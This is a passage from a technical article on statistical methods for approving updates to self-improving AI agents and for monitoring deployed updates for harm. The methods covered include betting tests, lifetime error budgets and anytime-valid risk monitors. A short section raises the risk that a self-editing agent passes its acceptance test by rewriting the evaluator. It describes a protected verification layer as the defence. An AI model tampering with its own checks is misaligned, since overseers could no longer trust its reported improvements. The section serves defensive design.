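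Even if each useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of approval, more than half of the approved updates could be useless. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are real improvements and the gate detects each with 80% probability. It then approves four good candidates on average, and the 5% limit allows an average of up to 4.75 false approvals among the other 95.

The guarantee also assumes that if a candidate is no better, the next task is a fair bet whatever the earlier results were. A proposer that has already seen results on the same 40 tasks can break this assumption, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reuse to experiment. Wu and colleagues prove that a test can reuse tasks and stay valid if the team freezes the candidate first, then draws tasks at random from the pool, putting each one back before the next draw. The result applies only to average performance on that pool, and a system that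 learns the pool through repeated feedback may improve on those tasks without improving on others.

### A budget for the whole series

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has formally proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for learning systems. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) instead require a statistical certificate, which limits the probability that the system *ever* approves a change that brings no improvement. This account follows their heavily revised text of September 2026.

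Number the tests $k = 1, 2, \dots$ in the order in which the team opens them, including those that end in rejection. Let $\mu_k$ be the candidate's true average score minus the incumbent's, let $H_k$ be the event that $\mu_k \le 0$, and let $A_k$ be the event that the gate approves. Before each test the team fixes an error level $\alpha_k$. A valid certificate must satisfy

$$P(A_k \mid \text{everything known before test } k) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{whenever } \mu_k \le 0.$$

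A betting test does this if it approves the change when wealth reaches $1/\alpha_k$. Wu and colleagues multiply wealth by $1+\lambda X$ after each task, where $X$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's and $\lambda$ is the fraction staked. They may also average the wealth of several such gamblers. With pass-or-fail scores and a single gambler staking $\lambda = 0.5$, wealth changes as it does in PACE, because a tie leaves it unchanged, but the two tests use different approval thresholds.

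SGM's thresholds come from an error budget $\delta$ for the system's whole life, for example 5%. One way to divide it is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

Added up over all $k$, the terms cancel in pairs and leave $\delta$, so the team needn't know how many tests there will be. The guarantee takes one line to prove:

$$P(\text{any false approval}) \le \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{H_k} P(A_k \mid \text{past})\right] \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

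The first step uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. In the middle, $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ equals 1 if the candidate is no better and 0 otherwise, so the certificate's condition applies wherever it is needed. The tests may depend on one another in any way, and a proposer may learn from every earlier result. If the score stays the same throughout and only approved changes alter the system, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every approved change was an improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate will approve any changes.

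With a budget of 5%, the first three tests run at 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, so wealth has to reach 40, 120 and 240. For the tenth test, it has to reach 2,200. With PACE's bet, the first candidate would pass after ten straight wins and the tenth after 19.

### Keeping the test out of the candidate's reach

An agent that can edit its own code might pass the test by changing it. Wu and colleagues therefore place the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that computes the certificate, and the record of the remaining budget in a protected verification layer that no candidate may bypass or rewrite. A change to any of these needs its own argument for why the test is still valid, and a certificate issued under the old rule can't authorise the change.

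The team first freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the stopping rule, then enters $\alpha_k$ in a permanent record before anyone sees a result. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its $\alpha_k$, and restarting the software must not reset $k$ to 1. Without these rules, a team could abandon tests that were going badly and try again at the first test's higher error level.

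The theorem holds only if the protected layer works as declared. If the support agent can write to the folder that holds the scoring script, the theorem no longer guarantees the 5% figure.

### Experiments with SGM

Wu and colleagues chose a task whose true scores they could compute, so that they could count false approvals exactly. The system approximates 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, which divides each integral's range into intervals, and an update changes the number of intervals. The score is the share of integrals with an error below a tolerance. Each run had 40 proposals, and each proposal first had to look better on eight sampled tasks. One gate adopted everything that passed this screen. Two others added a betting test on up to 1,024 further samples, one at 5% each time and the other under the lifetime budget. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs per gate at a tolerance of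 0.001.

| Gate | Runs with a false approval | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test each time | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then SGM | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM made no false approvals in 2,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, and it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Every run in which screening alone made a false approval included at least one update that lowered the score, so its errors did real damage. But the ordinary 5% test did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM, so this experiment supports using a confirmation test and not the lifetime budget in particular. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no false approvals and reached the same final score as both confirmation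 gates with fewer evaluations.

The second experiment used real models and ran for two rounds. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, then continued training it in three branches with different learning rates. They picked the branch that performed best on development data and tested it once, using a conventional fixed-sample test, on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

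The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, a gain of 11.9 points. The gate approved the candidate, which became the incumbent for the second round. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but in the confirmation test it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. These two attempts used two thirds of the 5% budget.

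On 12,804 images held back until the end, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. Continuing to train at the old learning rate would have given 68.8%. The run shows that the whole procedure can be carried out, including the step where later proposals start from the approved model. It provides little evidence about error rates, because the first gain was so large that any sensible test would have approved it, and Wu and colleagues note that an ordinary 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate.

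The revision no longer counts several earlier results as certified. It now treats an ImageNet-100 series of 40 proposals, two of which were adopted, as exploratory. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, an earlier gain of 5.5 points was measured against a different baseline, and the paired comparison gives 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the average gains were above 2 points, but the lower confidence bounds were below −66. A simulated moon-landing task also had positive average gains but negative lower bounds. The evidence for these changes never met SGM's standard, though the changes may still have been useful.

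### The price of a lifetime budget

As the error level shrinks, the gate misses more good candidates. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for a candidate with a gain of 0.10, which here means it wins 55% of paired comparisons and loses 45%, in a test limited to 512 comparisons. Power is the probability that the gate approves such a candidate once its test has begun.

| Error level | Power of SGM's test | Most that any test could achieve |
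|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Lifetime budget, 1st attempt (2.5%) | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd attempt (0.83%) | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th attempt (0.045%) | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th attempt (0.003%) | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss comes from the bet. The gambler stakes a fifth of the wealth each time, and at a gain of 0.10 that wealth does not tend to grow. A better bet would help, but the right-hand column shows that no test could approve more than about one in seven such candidates at the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also tried an average of six different bets, which had a power of only 1.7% for these candidates at that attempt.

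The cap of 512 comparisons causes much of the harm. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient sample size in a simple fixed-sample test. To detect a gain of 0.10 with 80% power, it gives about 1,800 comparisons at a significance level of 5%. Under the lifetime budget, it gives about 3,300 at the tenth attempt and 4,500 at the hundredth, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A lifetime budget is therefore practical for a team that can score more tasks for later candidates, but not for one limited to the same 40 tickets.

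Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of observations per test never increases, approvals in SGM's pass-or-fail model are certain to stop eventually. Their bound is much too loose to predict when the last approval will come.

### Per decision or over a lifetime

ZayxShawn considered a correction across the whole run and decided against it. A variant that controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of approvals that are false, sometimes missed the planted improvement entirely, and at the strictest setting it gained nothing. ZayxShawn also objects that a correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance. Dividing 5% equally among the tests does require this, but SGM's schedule does not.

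The argument for lifetime control is that approvals have lasting effects. Later candidates build on the approved version, and Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version doesn't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) goes further and treats an accepted edit as irreversible, which makes even one false approval worth preventing.

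Simulations by Wu and colleagues suggest that SGM's extra protection may add little. They mixed helpful, useless and harmful proposals in four settings, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each. A false approval occurred in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs when each proposal was tested at the 5% level, and in 0.15% to 0.20% under SGM. But 98.7% to 100% of that reduction came from runs in which the only falsely approved changes had no effect. In each setting, the 5% test approved a harmful change in at most one of the 2,000 runs.

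SGM also missed real improvements. Where the larger improvements were worth 0.25 each, it approved 5.0 helpful changes per run instead of 5.4. Where they were worth 0.10, it approved 0.3 instead of 1.3 and ended with about a quarter of the total gain. The harmful proposals in these simulations all lost 0.10, which a test detects fairly easily. The stricter gate might therefore help more in a system whose typical bad update does slight damage.

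Control per decision seems the better default for a team that monitors its updates and can roll them back within minutes. A useless page of instructions does the support team little harm, but the team loses the benefit of a missed improvement every day. Lifetime control makes more sense where an update triggers actions that a rollback can't undo, such as making payments or deleting data.

A team can also set an intermediate budget, such as 5% for the year. If it expects 52 updates, it can give each a level of 5%/52, or about 0.1%, and require wealth of 1,040 every time, whereas SGM's schedule would require more than 55,000 for the last update. Starting a fresh budget in January gives up the lifetime guarantee, as Wu and colleagues warn. The rolling allowance that Feng, Emerson and Simon use against bio-creep is similar.

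### When an edit changes the tasks

All these tests assume that the tasks stay the same whichever version handles them, but an update can itself change the tasks. If new instructions make the support agent's replies shorter, more customers may write back with questions, and the agent then receives tickets of a kind that was rare in the test set.

Sengupta's system, SEA, released in July 2026, has a gate that widens its error margin to allow for such shifts. It runs candidate and incumbent on the same tasks, computes a confidence sequence for the difference in score, and approves an edit if

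$$\text{lower confidence bound on the gain} - s\,W \ge -t.$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' score distributions, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $s$ measures how strongly a change in the agent alters its environment, and $t$ is a tolerated loss. Each test's error level again comes from a lifetime budget. Sengupta's schedule falls more slowly than $1/k^2$ and leaves more of the budget than SGM's does for tests after roughly the fiftieth. Sengupta found that the most obvious schedule of this kind adds up to 1.69 times the intended budget, so anyone who designs their own should check the sum.

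The correction deducts more when an edit brings a real gain, because $W$ is never smaller than the difference between the two average scores. At $s = 0.5$, the gate subtracts at least half of the observed gain, and at $s = 1$ no edit can show a positive result. The gate's behaviour therefore depends heavily on $s$, which Sengupta sets by hand because there is no known way to estimate it during operation with a guarantee. Sengupta also does not prove that the combined procedure keeps its error rate when the agent generates its own proposals.

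Sengupta left the gate out of the main trial because one round of gating took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. In that trial, agents repaired bugs in 52 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the gate approved no edits, so the configuration was the same as in a control with every algorithm switched off. The gate run solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29, a difference that Sengupta attributes to chance. That difference of seven tasks is larger than the gain of five that Sengupta reports for the full system on the same model.

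### Separating repairs from regressions

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a rule for validating changes to a harness. A harness is everything around a fixed language model: prompts, code, tools and the logic that connects them. The rule tests for repairs on tasks that the current harness fails and, separately, for new failures on tasks that it handles.

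Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the amount that the candidate's gain on tasks the incumbent failed adds to the overall score, and $D$ the average absolute change in score on tasks the incumbent did well. The overall gain is at least $L-(1-Z)D$. The rule approves a candidate if its estimated $L$ is at least $\tau$, its estimated $D$ is at most $\kappa$, and $\tau$ exceeds $(1-Z)\kappa$ by more than the possible estimation error.

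With a failure rate of 10% and a limit of 5 points, the support team would have to set $\tau$ above 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. A candidate would need to repair nearly half of all failures, before any allowance for sampling error. Once the agent succeeds on more than about 95% of tickets, even repairing every remaining failure would not be enough. Cai and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. It arises because the rule assumes that every candidate causes the full loss allowed. Their second rule subtracts only the losses observed in testing, plus an allowance for error, so it can approve improvements above the ceiling.

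Both rules need many repeated runs, since two runs of the same version differ by chance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every ticket, two runs of an unchanged version will disagree on 18% of tickets on average. The team also has to collect new reference data after each approval, because the old labels show where the previous version failed and the team has already used them to choose its successor.

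Cai and colleagues set an error probability for each step. If these probabilities add up to at most $\beta$ over a planned series, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each approval. This uses the same union bound as SGM, but also guarantees an amount of improvement.

Cai and colleagues tested the gate on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 96 outputs each, which were validated on 48 tasks at a time. Only 2 of the 288 outputs passed. But on separate tasks, with three runs per version, between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs appeared to meet the target, which was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50 points on the others.

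Those percentages are rough estimates with wide intervals, but further runs confirmed that at least one unapproved candidate was a real improvement. Its estimated contribution in the original validation was 14.6 points, and the gate rejected it because the lower bound was 3.8. When a gate approves almost nothing, the team should therefore check whether the proposals are poor or the test set is too small.

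Cai and colleagues call their first rule "Two-Gate", but Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) had already used that name for a different rule in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The earlier rule requires a minimum improvement on independent validation data and caps the complexity of the models that the system can reach. The cap addresses systems that keep enlarging their own models. Each enlargement may look useful on the data at hand, but if complexity can grow without limit, a task that was learnable from limited data may no longer be.

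### What the certificate leaves open after release

An approval certificate applies to a frozen version of the system, a scoring rule and a distribution of tasks, all fixed before the test. If the evaluator misjudges the outputs, the certified improvement is real but in the wrong quantity. The certificate also covers only average performance, and Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit rare, catastrophic losses.

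Small shifts in the live tasks can cancel a certified gain. Suppose the support team has certified an improvement of 1 point, and a new kind of ticket then makes up 1% of traffic. If the old version would have handled all of these tickets and the new one handles none, the gain is gone. Cai and colleagues can extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting a measure of the total drift, but the team has to know how large the drift is. If customers change their behaviour in response to the update, the team needs a limit on that effect to make a similar correction, and it needs the limit before release, when no one has observed the effect. According to Wu and colleagues, giving each time period its own error budget does not solve the problem either.

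The team can't renew the certificate by adding live scores to the old test unless it planned for this and the tasks still come from the distribution it declared. Even then, the test would only measure evidence that the update is better. Detecting harm requires a separate test with its own error budget, because $\delta$ limits the probability of wrong approvals, not false alarms.

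## Building a monitor for a live update

Once customers are using an approved update, the support team can start its separate test for harm. Such a monitor has two standard designs. One compares confidence limits on the failure rate before and after the change, and the other bets directly against the hypothesis that the update is acceptable.

### Comparing confidence limits

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a procedure that works for any bounded loss, meaning a penalty per task with a known minimum and maximum. The average loss is the risk. If the support team counts 1 for a failed task and 0 for a pass, the risk is the failure rate. A penalty in dollars would need a cap, because a single unlimited loss could outweigh any amount of earlier data. The steps are:

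1. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 3 points, and a total false-alarm probability δ, such as 5%.
2. Divide δ between the two confidence limits below, usually equally.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit $U$ on the earlier risk. This sample has a fixed size, so an ordinary limit will do.
4. After each live task or batch, compute a lower confidence limit $L_t$ on the live risk from a confidence sequence.
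5. Raise the alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the update is acceptable, a false alarm can occur only if $U$ is below the true earlier risk or $L_t$ at some point exceeds the true live risk. Each of these has a probability of at most δ/2, so the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is at most δ.

Suppose the support agent has improved since its first version, and the last version failed 50 of 1,000 scored tasks. The upper limit on the last version's failure rate is about 6.5%, so with a tolerance of 3 points, the team raises the alarm when the lower limit on the new version's live failure rate passes 9.5%. If the new version's true failure rate is 13%, the alarm takes about 590 tasks on average, even with well-chosen bets. If the team knew that the last version's rate was exactly 5%, it could set the threshold at 8% and would need only about 210 tasks.

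An update that fails 9% of tasks is worse than the earlier version by more than the tolerance. With the line at 9.5%, though, the monitor will probably never detect it, because live data don't improve the estimate of the earlier version's failure rate. If the team had scored the earlier version on 10,000 tasks, the line would be about 8.4%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the procedure for a fixed model whose data change, so their earlier sample is the model's own pre-release test set. The support team could use such a sample to check whether an update performs as well in use as in testing. Alternatively, the team could skip step 3 and compare $L_t$ with a fixed limit.

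### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many drift detectors raise an alarm whenever live data stop resembling earlier data. A retailer's support agent would set off such a detector every December, even if it handled Christmas tickets well. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm only when the risk rises.

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested this on simulated points from two overlapping classes. At release, 25% of the points belonged to class 1, on which the classifier makes more mistakes. Their formula gives an error rate of 12.7% at that share and 26% at a share of 75%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift becomes harmful at a share of about 44%. They tried 20 shares between 10% and 90%, with up to 2,000 live points and 250 repetitions for each. Larger harms set off the alarm sooner, and monitors that used betting to compute their limits detected harmful shifts most often. The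 earlier sample had 1,000 points, which added about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the alarm line.

They also ran the monitor on two image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits, and a 10-point increase in its error rate counted as harmful. Among the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. The result held for five separately trained networks. The other classifier produced a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a 5-point increase in how often the set omitted the true label counted as harmful. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently set off the alarm.

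For comparison, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales, which are betting tests of whether data still arrive as if from one unchanging source. They simulated two slow drifts in the share of class 1, from 10% to 45% and from 50% to 85%. Only the drift to 85% did substantial harm, but the betting wealth behaved similarly in both. The tests also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first live task, because the live data never changed after that. An update that is bad from release produces the same kind of shift.

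All these experiments used simple classifiers and inputs whose correct answers were known. They show that the method can tell harmful changes from harmless ones when labels are available. How quickly a support team would get a result depends on how many tickets it can score.

### Betting against a fixed limit

The other construction needs no confidence limits. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor a fixed risk limit $m$ with the wealth

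$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < 1/m,$$

where $X_i$ is the loss on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake. The upper limit on the stake keeps wealth positive even when the loss is zero. The gambler may change the stake from task to task but must set it before seeing the next score. If every task's expected loss, given the past, is at most $m$, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm.

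Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that every fair betting game on the mean of a bounded score has this form. The team then only has to decide how much to stake.

Suppose the support team sets a failure-rate limit of 5% and most wants to detect a rate of 8%. A likelihood-ratio bet tuned to 8% multiplies wealth by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after a failure and by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968 after a pass. The stake is λ ≈ 0.63, far below the maximum of 20. The table shows the first 25 tasks of a version that fails tasks 8 and 20.

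| Tasks | Results | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7 passes | 0.968⁷ ≈ 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | failure | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 9–19 | 11 passes | 0.968¹¹ ≈ 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 | failure | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| 21–25 | 5 passes | 0.968⁵ ≈ 0.85 | 1.22 |

About 15 passes cancel one failure. With a fixed stake, the order of passes and failures doesn't affect wealth, so the team can simply count failures and tasks. Wealth reaches 100 when the number of failures reaches about 9.2 plus 6.4% of the number of tasks. An alarm at wealth 100 therefore needs 16 failures in the first 100 tasks, 42 in the first 500, or 74 in the first 1,000. For an alarm at wealth 20, 6.0 replaces 9.2, and the numbers of failures are 13, 38 and 70.

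### How long the alarm takes

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a monitor can have a valid false-alarm guarantee and still be useless. A bet that always returns the stake is fair, but its wealth stays at 1 forever. The usual measure of speed is the average growth in the logarithm of wealth, because logarithms turn a product of payouts into a sum. If the support agent's true failure rate is 8%, the average growth per task is

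$$0.08\,\ln\frac{0.08}{0.05} + 0.92\,\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95} \approx 0.0081.$$

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so an alarm at wealth 100 takes about 4.61/0.0081 ≈ 570 tasks. In that time the agent fails about 46 scored tasks, about 17 more than the limit allows. An alarm at wealth 20 comes sooner, after about 370 tasks and 11 excess failures, but its false-alarm limit is 5% instead of 1%.

These figures ignore overshoot, which adds at most 58 tasks to either average. Individual runs vary much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 400 tasks for the alarm at 100, so a team shouldn't treat 570 tasks as a deadline.

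Smaller harms take much longer to detect. If the true rate is 6.5%, half as far above the limit as 8%, even the best bet needs about 1,380 tasks to reach a wealth of 20, nearly four times as many as at 8%. All these calculations assume that the update is harmful from the first task. Harm that begins later takes longer to detect because the gambler has usually lost money by then.

### Betting on the difference between versions

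To keep a week of hard tickets from setting off the alarm, the team can also run the earlier version and bet on the difference between the two. Let $D_i$ be the earlier version's score minus the update's score, so that a positive value means harm. With pass-or-fail scores, $D_i$ is 1 if only the update fails, −1 if only the earlier version fails and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the expected difference, given the past, is at most the margin ε. The wealth is

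$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(D_i-\varepsilon)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i \le \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The permitted stake is much smaller because the gambler's worst result is now $D_i = -1$, which multiplies wealth by $1-\lambda_i(1+\varepsilon)$. With a margin of 3 points, the largest stake is about 0.97, and betting the maximum loses everything the first time only the earlier version fails. A stake of 0.3 multiplies wealth by 1.291 when only the update fails, by 0.691 when only the earlier version fails and by 0.991 on a tie. Ties reduce wealth, unlike in PACE, because each one is slight evidence that the loss from the update is smaller than the margin.

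Both versions can attempt the same ticket if the second answer goes only to the reviewer. This is impossible when the agent issues a refund, so the team may instead use a holdback, a random share of traffic that the earlier version still serves. The team then pairs each scored ticket from the update with one from the holdback.

Suppose the earlier version fails 5% of tasks and the update fails 11%, a loss of 6 points against a margin of 3. Suppose also that when they run on shared tickets, both versions fail 3% of the time, only the update fails 8% and only the earlier version fails 2%. A monitor with a stake of 0.3 then reaches wealth of 20 after about 610 pairs. On separate tickets, where failures no longer coincide, a suitable stake of 0.2 needs about 950 pairs. A monitor with a fixed limit of 8% would detect the same update after about 540 single scores. Each pair takes two scores, so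 the paired monitor needs more than twice as many, but it protects against hard weeks.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) removes shared shocks in another way, for models that predict which borrowers will default. The method takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only how the defaults are distributed among borrowers with different risk scores. A recession that multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor therefore doesn't count against the model. This method avoids running two versions, but it would miss an update that made a support agent worse on all tickets alike.

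### Choosing the stake

A fixed stake works well if the team has a particular harm in mind. The next table gives the approximate number of tasks before wealth reaches 20, with a limit of 5% and overshoot ignored. "Shrinks" means that wealth tends to fall.

| Bet | True rate 6% | True rate 8% | True rate 10% | True rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 6% | 3,020 | 620 | 340 | 160 |
| Tuned to 8% | shrinks | 370 | 170 | 70 |
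| Tuned to 15% | shrinks | shrinks | 310 | 40 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 4,130 | 510 | 230 | 60 |

Staking too little delays the alarm, while staking too much may prevent it. If the true rate is 6%, the bet tuned to 8% has at most a 45% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 8%, which is 60% above the limit, the bet tuned to 15% has at most a 48% chance. A team that is unsure should therefore tune its bet to the smallest harm it needs to catch.

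The mixture gives each gambler a third of the initial wealth and adds up their holdings. The total reaches 20 no later than the most successful gambler, betting alone from a wealth of 1, would have reached 60. The mixture therefore takes at most about 37% longer than the best of the three bets, whichever that turns out to be. This makes it a good choice for a team that can't say how bad a bad update might be.

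The stake can also follow the data. Timans and colleagues use a formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that approximately maximizes growth:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu_{t-1}-m}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}+(\hat\mu_{t-1}-m)^2},\ \frac{1}{2m}\right\}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ are the mean and variance of the losses before task $t$. While the observed failure rate is below the limit, the stake is zero and the gambler's wealth does not change. When the rate is above the limit, the stake grows with the difference between them and shrinks with the variance. Because the stake is capped at $1/(2m)$, one pass can reduce the gambler's wealth by at most half.

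If the observed rate settles at 8%, the formula gives a stake of about 0.40. The best stake is 0.63, so using the approximation takes about 12% more tasks. Early stakes are less reliable because they depend on a handful of scores. In their experiments, Timans and colleagues collected about 100 observations before testing.

A team that wants to try several staking rules on the live data has to fix them in advance and average their wealth, as in the mixture.

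### Choosing the bound

Monitoring software often offers a choice of bounds, which differ mainly in what they assume about the variance of the scores. Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the scores and allows for the largest variance possible within it. For pass/fail scores, that is 0.25, the variance at a failure rate of 50%. The support agent's failure rate of 8% gives a variance of only 0.074, so Hoeffding's bound makes its monitor much too cautious. An empirical-Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data. A betting bound uses the wealth formula directly and avoids the approximations behind the other two.

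If the team tunes each method to a true rate of 8% and a limit of 5%, Hoeffding's method needs about 1,660 tasks to reach wealth of 20, the empirical-Bernstein method about 620, and direct betting about 370. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the three methods performed about equally on fair coin tosses, which have the largest possible variance. Betting did best in the simulations with low-variance, lopsided data, which is the kind of data an agent that rarely fails produces.

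Timans and colleagues found the same ranking on real data. In one experiment, they monitored a satellite image classifier trained on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection, using the last five years as the live stream. Direct betting detected unacceptable error sooner than every other method that controlled false alarms. Checking whether the average error so far had passed the limit was faster still, but often raised the alarm too early. They set both the error limit and the false-alarm probability at 10%, which is more lenient than most teams would choose.

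Even if the failure rate drifts, an empirical-Bernstein bound is useful for monitoring its average so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one on a simulated stream in which the share of the harder class rose by 10 percentage points every 200 tasks, and the monitor consistently detected the harmful increase in average risk.

GLIDE's software uses the same kind of bound and treats each batch, such as a week's scores, as one observation. After $t$ batches, the lower limit on the running average $\bar R_t$ is

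$$L_t = \bar R_t - \frac{u(V_t)}{t},$$

where $V_t$ adds up the squared differences between each batch's result and the average of the batches before it. The function $u$ gives the largest total deviation that the gambler's wealth still allows. It comes from a mixture over all stakes between 0 and 1, so the user has no stake to choose. A noisy stream has a larger $V_t$ and therefore a lower limit.

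GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* applies this to a simulated troubleshooting assistant that gives false information in 28% of conversations, with an alarm threshold of 30%. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. Over 50 weeks without change, ordinary weekly confidence intervals raised four false alarms and the monitor raised none. After 1,000 human checks, the running estimate was 29.9% and its lower limit was 24.8%. The gap was this wide even though the tutorial used 70% confidence, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm. It would be wider at 95% confidence, so a team with few human checks can expect to detect only large changes.

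### Monitoring several settings at once

A team may not have to withdraw the whole update after an alarm. Suppose the support agent passes a ticket to a person when its confidence is below some threshold. Timans and colleagues run a separate wealth process for each possible threshold and keep the thresholds whose wealth has not reached the alarm level. If the current threshold is ruled out but a higher one remains, the team may be able to keep the update and hand over more tickets. If none remains, the model itself needs to change.

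The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a team that keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best. Timans and colleagues leave the correction for this to other work. The team also needs scores for answers the agent drafted but did not send, in order to calculate what would have happened under each threshold.

### How much traffic to expose

A team can release an update to a small share of customers and watch the monitor before extending it to everyone. The number of scored tasks needed for an alarm stays the same, but the effect on customers depends on whether the team can score every ticket.

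Suppose the agent handles 400 tickets a day, the failure limit is 5%, the true failure rate is 8% and the team raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20. The table compares an automatic scorer, which scores every ticket the update handles, with a reviewer, who scores 20 of them a day. Excess failures are those beyond the 5% limit, including failures on unscored tickets.

| Share of traffic on the update | Every ticket scored: days to alarm | Every ticket scored: excess failures | 20 scored a day: days to alarm | 20 scored a day: excess failures |
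|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 11 | 19 | 110 |
| 100% | 1 | 11 | 19 | 220 |

If the team scores every ticket, sending a smaller share of tickets to the update delays the alarm but doesn't reduce the expected number of excess failures. Starting small still gives people time to notice problems that the score doesn't measure, and it means a very bad update harms fewer customers before anyone can react.

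If the reviewer can score only 20 tickets a day, exposing more than 20 a day to the update adds failures without making the alarm sound sooner. The team should start with about 5% of traffic and expand only when it is willing to accept more unseen failures. Until then, the other 95% of customers wait longer for a good update. If the team compares the update with a holdback, it has to split the reviewer's 20 daily scores between the two versions, which delays the alarm.

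### Rare harms

Some failures are too serious to tolerate in 5% of tasks. Suppose the team accepts at most one wrongly deleted customer account in 100,000 tasks, and the new version deletes one in 10,000. A bet tuned to the higher rate multiplies wealth by 10 after each deletion and by 0.99991 after any other task. The average growth is

$$0.0001 \times \ln 10 - 0.00009 \approx 0.00014$$

per task. Wealth of 100 therefore takes about 33,000 tasks, during which the agent deletes about three accounts. Overshoot matters more here, because each deletion multiplies wealth by 10, and the exact average lies somewhere between 33,000 and 49,000 tasks. The alarm can't come before the third deletion, since two deletions leave wealth just short of 100.

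The number of harms before the alarm depends on the ratio of the true rate to the limit, and hardly at all on how rare the harm is. If the true rate and the limit were both 1,000 times lower, the monitor would still need about three deletions to raise the alarm, but they would take 33 million tasks to occur.

Changing the bet can make a single deletion conclusive only for a short period. A version exactly at the limit has about a 1% chance of deleting an account in its first 1,000 tasks, so raising an alarm after any deletion in that period uses up a 1% false-alarm budget. Over 100,000 tasks, the same version has a 63% chance of at least one deletion.

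Showing that the update is safe takes even more data. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 tasks without a single deletion, because

$$(1-0.00001)^{300{,}000} \approx 0.05.$$

If one deletion occurs, a test planned for a fixed number of tasks would need about 474,000 tasks. A gambler who bets as much as possible on safety also reaches a wealth of 20 after about 300,000 clean tasks, so constant checking requires no extra tasks in this case, but a single deletion reduces the gambler's wealth to zero. A reviewer who scores 20 tasks per working day would need about 60 years to score 300,000. Timans and colleagues add that such a result holds for the future only if the tasks keep coming from the same distribution, which is hard to defend even over one year.

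In the meantime, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. After 30,000 tasks with no deletions, the 95% upper limit on the deletion rate is still about 1 in 10,000, ten times what the team accepts. The monitor's guarantee limits false alarms, but not the number of harms that may occur before a true alarm.

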